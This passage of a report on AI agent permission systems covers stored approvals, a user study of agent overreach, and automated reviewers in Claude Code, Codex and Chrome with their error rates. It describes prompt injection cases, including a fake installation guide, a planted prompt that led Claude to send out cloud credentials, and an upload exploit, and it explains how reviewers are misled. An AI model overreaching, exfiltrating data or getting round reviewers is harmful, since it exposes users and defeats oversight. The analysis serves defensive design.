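A project can also change after the user has trusted it. For example, a colleague's update may add an MCP server a year later. For servers configured outside the project, Microsoft notes that the editor can ask again after the configuration changes. Its documentation doesn't describe asking again about a trusted folder, where it would be just as useful.

Prompts about fetched pages distinguish more clearly between trusting a source and trusting its content. Microsoft's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025), the notes for a release that came out that November, describes a new review of outside data before the agent uses it. In the version of the agent that still has this review, users can store separate answers about contacting a site and letting its content in. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes web address rules that can make the same distinction. A stored yes to contacting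 a site is fairly easy to justify, but storing one for its content means that pages not yet written will skip the review.

The same Microsoft release that made the question about content more precise also let users trust all the tools from one server or extension at once, so they could avoid many questions about tools.

### How coding users widen their permissions

Many programmers store their answers as very broad rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for Bash, a widely used shell, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had a rule for an interpreter, such as one allowing any command that starts with "python". Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice, since a Python program can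 delete files, send data or start other programs.

It isn't clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had effectively switched off the prompts for shell commands, and in the second, about half had. Either way, Anthropic found that the practice was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

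Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had avoided prompts in ways other than allow-rules, either by using the mode that bypasses permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. It found that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

These numbers don't show how many users were taking a serious risk. Someone who works in an isolated environment can reasonably allow everything there. But for anyone who installs software on their main computer, a broad rule removes the question even when the command is harmful. If the last step of the fake PhotoSort guide is "python install.py", a user with the Python rule gets no action approval before it runs.

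Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, ignores rules this broad but leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who returns to manual approval for more control may get less than they expect, because a rule they wrote months ago lets most commands run.

### Yan's test of rules written in advance

People outside the software industry may store answers differently. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and the user's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or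 reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

The assistant attempted these on its own initiative. No attacker had planted instructions in anything it read, so the study concerns an overeager agent and doesn't test prompt injection or data injection.

Yan compared three designs:

- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model had assessed each action before the study. Eight actions ran without a prompt, and participants decided the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
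- With user-written rules, participants first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total | Time spent, including setup |
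|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120.0 s |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the time saved could have been due to chance.

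Participants set most of the rules to leave the decision until later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions between them. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 led to prompts. Participants explicitly approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

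"Ask" was often a sensible choice. The spending category covered both the $35 airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. This explanation doesn't work as well for private information, because every action in that category was overreach. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" there and only 10 chose "never", although they couldn't know which requests would come.

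### Why people with rules approved more

The approval rates of 40.3, 46.1 and 66.8 percent aren't quite comparable, because the third leaves out the most cautious answers. Everybody in the first two groups answered prompts about all seven overreach actions, while people with rules saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask". Anyone who had chosen "never" for private information, for example, got no prompt about their bank transactions.

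This can explain only part of the gap. If every "never" counts as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, the group with rules accepted 148 of 245 overreach actions, or about 60 percent. That is still about 20 percentage points above the rate for the group asked to approve each action.

The full comparison also isn't completely random, because Yan recruited some participants later and assigned all of them to the rules group. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the difference in blocked overreach was 25.0 points. The later recruits therefore probably didn't create the effect, although only 16 of those 94 people had rules.

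It isn't clear from the study why people with rules approved more, because the designs differed in several ways at once. Seeing fewer prompts probably wasn't the cause, since the automated review group saw slightly fewer still and approved far less. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already taken precautions, or took each prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Finding out would require an experiment that showed everyone the same prompts and varied only whether they had written rules beforehand.

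Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake, because Yan defined it by the assigned tasks, not by what participants wanted. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes, as did 88.2 percent of those who reviewed each action. Many presumably found the call helpful, and no real money or messages were at stake.

But some answers contradicted the preferences participants had given before the simulated day began, when they said how an assistant should handle examples of such actions. Participants in the rules group saw 56 prompts for actions they had personally said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the specific case, or they may not have thought much about it. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the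 weaker protection.

Rules in everyday language also need software that can recognise what they cover. Yan separately tested a model that used tools' names and descriptions to sort them by kind of action. In a simulation with "never" rules, it let through 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4 percent that it shouldn't have. Yan used ordinary descriptions, so a malicious tool with a misleading one might get through more often.

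Yan's participants mostly kept the right to decide later, while many of Anthropic's users gave it up. The two groups differ in occupation and in when they chose. Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen any prompts from the assistant, whereas programmers may write theirs after weeks of interruptions, when "always allow" would spare them more. If the timing explains the difference, home users could also come to prefer broad rules once they use agents every day.

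### Rules for storing an answer

Yan suggests that an agent could watch for repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. This would suit people who can't decide about a whole category in advance. But if someone has been clicking yes by habit, the rule could make that permission permanent. The agent should therefore list the actions the rule would have allowed in the past month, so the user can check them before agreeing.

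By default, the user's answer should apply only to the case at hand, as it does for commands, web fetches and file access in the current Visual Studio Code agent. Microsoft also advises users to choose one-time approval when they are unsure. If the user wants the answer to cover future cases, the first option should be the narrowest rule that would keep the same question from coming up again. Permission to read a source shouldn't include permission to follow its instructions, and a rule for one task shouldn't carry over to others.

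If a rule expires on a fixed date, people who use it every day have to answer the same question again, and they will probably renew it without thinking. A rule that lapses after a month without use interrupts almost nobody and removes permissions that the user has forgotten. A rule should also lapse when the thing it covers changes, for example when a project adds a new server or a repository gets a new owner. Approval "for this session" is ambiguous, because in Visual Studio Code it can still apply when the user resumes the session, even if they closed the window in between.

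Withdrawing an answer should be as easy as giving it. Visual Studio Code has one command for reviewing stored tool approvals and another for clearing them all. Folder trust can be harder to undo, because a folder that inherits trust from its parent has no "Don't Trust" button, so the user has to find the parent in a list. Sessions on remote machines also keep their own approvals. An agent should show all stored answers in one place, with the date of each answer and what it has allowed since. Withdrawing an answer doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so if it has exposed a password, the user still has to change it.

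Whether an answer can be permanent should depend on who can change the content:

| Content | Who else can change it | Longest answer to store |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that only the user can edit | Nobody, unless the account is compromised | Until the user withdraws it |
| Calendar events | Anyone who can send an invitation | Until withdrawn, for events the user created |
| Emails from a colleague | The colleague and anyone they quote | Until withdrawn for quoting, once for following instructions |
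| A page on the company wiki | Other employees | Until the page changes |
| An installation guide from the web | Its publisher and anyone who takes over the account | Once, or for that exact version |

Refusals can last longer than approvals, since a mistaken refusal blocks a task but doesn't give an attacker access. The agent should still tell the user when a stored refusal stops their work. Permanently refusing the account "photosort-team" wouldn't protect the user much, because the attacker can open another account in minutes, and refusing all of GitHub would block the genuine guide too.

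The PhotoSort alert should therefore not offer "always trust this publisher". If a user needs to install the program on ten machines, the system could save the guide and the downloaded file, and reuse the user's answer only while both are unchanged.

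## Handing the decision to an automated reviewer, or removing the need to ask

An automated reviewer judges each new action rather than reusing an earlier answer, as a standing rule does, and it isn't subject to fatigue. The main example in use is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic built mostly for people who had turned off the prompts altogether.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user review the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewer, unless a narrow standing rule already allows them.

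Auto mode also has a scanner, which examines web pages, files and command outputs before the agent reads them. If text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scanner still lets it through but adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should return to what the user asked for.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same input goes to a second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

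The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a misled agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes all retrieved text so that an attacker can't address the reviewer directly. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some web address, and the agent tries to do it. The reviewer hasn't read the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask for this. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that read everything was worse at recognising overreach. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

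Leaving out the retrieved text also hides where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

The fake PhotoSort guide exploits the same gap. The reviewer sees the user's request to follow the installation guide, and the agent's command to download and run a script. It doesn't see the guide, and it knows the publisher only if the account's name appears in an address the agent used. Anthropic tells the reviewer to judge what a command really does, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer examines the program. But the agent didn't write this script, and the script's contents never appear in the tool calls.

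The reviewer might still block the installation. According to Anthropic, it trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project listed in its settings by default, and one of its more than twenty block rules covers running code from outside repositories. That rule applies equally to the genuine guide. If the reviewer decides that the user's request overrides the rule, it will allow the installation from either guide.

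### How many dangerous actions get through

In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent that got through amounts to about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 percent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

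In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had approved it. For example, if a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer might treat that as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

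At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 100 harmless actions is about a third. But a block usually doesn't stop the work, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no one to ask. This is a good time to ask because something has probably gone wrong, but the user may not have followed the work up to that point.

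Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Outside groups have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic never received, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but this figure includes the attacks used to improve the reviewer.

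Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run the prompt injection test mentioned earlier, which tried 72 scenarios ten times on each model. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded. This reveals little about how well the reviewer works, because an average of only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded even without safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

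The same test is more informative about the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. With full access and no reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03 percent of attempts. Adding OpenAI's reviewer cut that rate by about 70 percent, to 5.83 percent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before the results came out, so results with the new version could differ. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in either company's own browser extension.

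In September 2026, a security researcher reported defeating auto mode.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for business teams on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* for the news site 9to5Mac. Large companies and developers who pay through the programming interface kept manual approval at first.

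On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode from the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends automated review beyond programming, but the published safety data covers only Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Users can still write rules that make Claude Code ask for permission.

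### Reviewers in Codex and Chrome

OpenAI's Auto-review judges fewer actions because Codex runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on files and network access. Codex can act without review inside the sandbox, and the reviewer decides only on requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

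Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When deletion and tampering were included, the rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2 percent, although the OpenAI researchers thought most of the additional misses weren't serious.

They also found that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that staff would approve, but it doesn't show that Auto-review judges well, because staff may have approved some of those requests out of habit.

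Unlike auto mode's reviewer, Auto-review can read what the agent has retrieved. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore read the PhotoSort guide and notice that the account is 12 days old, but it would also receive the attacker's text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

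Chrome's User Alignment Critic resembles auto mode's reviewer. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a separate model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, never the raw web page. Parker gives no error rates.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
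| Product | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages | The user's goal and metadata about the action |
| What it reviews | Most shell commands and web requests | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Each action the browser agent proposes |
| When control returns to the user | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Possibly after repeated failures |

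Chrome also leaves some decisions to the user. The agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to stop before it buys something, makes a payment or sends a message. These are mostly questions about what the user wants, such as whether to buy the T-shirt, and a user can answer them without security training.

In Codex, a user can overrule the reviewer's refusal, but only for one attempt at that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again and can still refuse it if the company's policy doesn't let users make that decision. As of May 2026, users still answered Codex's prompts themselves by default, and Auto-review was optional.

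### The case for a human decision

Wang and colleagues, whose survey of 21 products appeared earlier, argue that a language model shouldn't have the final say, because a reviewer compares actions with the user's prompt and prompts are imprecise. In one of their examples, a user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which unintentionally authorises whatever an attacker has written there. The request to follow the PhotoSort guide has the same problem. Anthropic's results support the argument, since most of the misses it examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to. Auto mode may add to the problem, because Anthropic has it encourage Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

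They next argue that some facts are known only to the user, so even a perfect model would lack them. That is true of the planted line on the to-do list. But the user may not know who really makes PhotoSort either, and software might be able to look it up. The argument therefore supports asking users about their own affairs much more than it supports asking them about strangers.

Wang and colleagues also object that an attack that deceives the agent may deceive a reviewer built from a similar model. Auto mode and Chrome reduce this risk by withholding the retrieved text from the reviewer, but that doesn't help when the attack comes through the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing a colleague a ready-made prompt to run. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude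 did so in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that looks for the user's intent would have found the instruction in the user's own message.

The exercise took place before auto mode existed, and the hard denies should now cover such a command if the reviewer recognises it. But the attacker had deceived the employee too, so asking that employee for approval wouldn't clearly have worked better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the upload or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

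Wang and colleagues also regard a direct statement from the user as more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants. For example, a rule that allows reading only within the project folder leaves nothing to interpret. The argument is strong for fixed rules but weaker for prompts, because a hurried click may not express what the user wants. In the earlier comparison with paid testers, the automated reviewer stopped dangerous commands far more often than the testers did.

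Finally, they cite industry practice, writing that as of April 2026 no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But auto mode had been available as a preview since March, and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. In both products, a shell command that reaches the reviewer can run because a model approved it, without any person seeing it. The survey also found no product that checks actions against the user's original request, but auto mode does this, as does the critic Google announced for Chrome in December 2025.

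The claim still holds in a broader sense, because people choose which folders the agent can use, write the rules and can take back control, so no product leaves everything to a model. But it is out of date for individual actions, because a model now makes those decisions by default for many users. This change undermines the argument from industry practice, but it doesn't prove that automated reviewers are safe, since companies also have commercial reasons to remove interruptions. Anthropic, for example, reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests.

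Wang and colleagues say that two of their arguments would hold even if models improved. A better model still won't have facts that only the user has, and a stronger reviewer may face stronger attacks. They would use models to filter out the clear cases and draft rules, and leave the remaining decisions to the user. They cite a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy, but that figure means little without the share of requests that users approved. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 97 percent of the time there.

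### Limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement

Wrong decisions matter less if the agent can't do much damage. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Most work can proceed within these limits, so the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Anthropic explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send the user's login keys to an attacker if it had open network access, and free access to files could let it break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

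The drawback is that a lot of ordinary work needs the network or other parts of the machine. An installer has to download files, for example, so somebody has to configure an exception. Exceptions can also allow more than they seem to. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox let the documents through because the destination was on its approved list. If a builder allows access to GitHub so that the agent can install PhotoSort, a malicious script may be able to upload files there too.

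Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own files and can reach only the folders the user shares with it. Anthropic chose this design because it thought office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands. In the first version, however, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and companies' security software couldn't inspect what happened inside it. A hijacked agent can still ruin the files in a shared folder, so users can share the folder as read-only or forbid deletions.

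Even fixed limits can contain mistakes. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened a folder downloaded from a stranger, and Claude Code ran a command from the folder's settings before showing the prompt about whether to trust the folder, so declining could not stop the command.

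Software can also block data flows instead of asking about them. PFI or CaMeL could refuse whenever untrusted data was about to reach a sensitive tool. Chrome's design includes a list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may click and type, both limited to what the task needs. The first version tracked only the second list. Blocking is dependable but rules out useful work, such as emailing Alice a summary of the news. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES could finish only about half the tasks without a person's approval, so an agent that never asked would have to abandon the rest.

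A simpler approach is to look at which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it away. Taking away any one of them prevents the theft, but each has a price:

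- Without private data, the agent can research a trip on the web but can't check the user's calendar.
- Without untrusted content, it can work with the user's own notes but can't read incoming email or search the web.
- Without outside communication, it can read both and draft a reply, but the user has to send it. The agent also can't open web addresses that it has composed itself, because an address can carry stolen data.

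Willison prefers this to filters because a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks still lets a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the attacker would probably succeed within 14 attempts. Anthropic also reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed more often with persistence. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

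Separating these abilities prevents data theft but not other damage. A malicious script can delete files without private data leaving the machine, so an agent that installs software needs a sandbox as well.

### Sorting cases into allow, block, ask and review

A builder can combine these measures by putting each action through four tests, in this order:

1. **Allow** the action if the worst result would stay inside an isolated environment or the user could easily undo it.
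2. **Block** it if it could do serious harm and the task has no ordinary need for it. Users with an unusual need should have a slower route through the settings, like the one Microsoft left for Office macros.
3. **Ask the user** if the decision depends on something that they know and the software can't find out, such as whether they wrote a line or whether an address belongs to their accountant.
4. **Send everything else to an automated reviewer.** If the reviewer can't settle the matter, the action should run in isolation or wait.

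Fixed code can apply most of the rules for allowing and blocking actions. Asking the user comes before automated review because a reviewing model that lacks a fact may still answer confidently. The builder should therefore decide in advance which kinds of action depend on the user's knowledge, rather than rely on the reviewer to identify them.

For the PhotoSort guide, the installation splits into several decisions:

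| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the guide and read it | Allow | The model that reads it can't reach the user's files or shell |
| Look up the publisher in a software catalogue | Allow | The software can check this better than most users |
| Install the program in isolation, with copies of a few photos | Allow | A malicious script could damage only the copies |
| Read saved passwords or add a login key | Block | Installing a photo program requires neither |
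| Install outside isolation, publisher unconfirmed | Block, with a slower route | Neither the user nor a reviewer can tell whether the guide is genuine |
| Install outside isolation, publisher confirmed | Automated review | The reviewer can check each command against the request |
| Give the isolated program access to the original photos | Ask the user | Only the user knows how much the photos matter and whether they have a backup |

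This arrangement lets a user try PhotoSort without first judging its publisher. The genuine guide and the fake one both run, but the fake one reaches only the copies. The question about the original photos still requires some trust in the program, but users can answer it based on what they are willing to risk. Sharing the folder without permission to delete would reduce that risk, although a malicious program could still overwrite the pictures.

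The installer has to download files, but if the connection stays open while the program can read the photos, a stranger's code has both private data and a way to send it out, which is Willison's dangerous combination. The system should therefore finish the download and cut the connection before adding the photos. Some programs won't work offline, for example because they look up where each picture was taken. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, and a user could similarly test PhotoSort on pictures they wouldn't mind seeing published.
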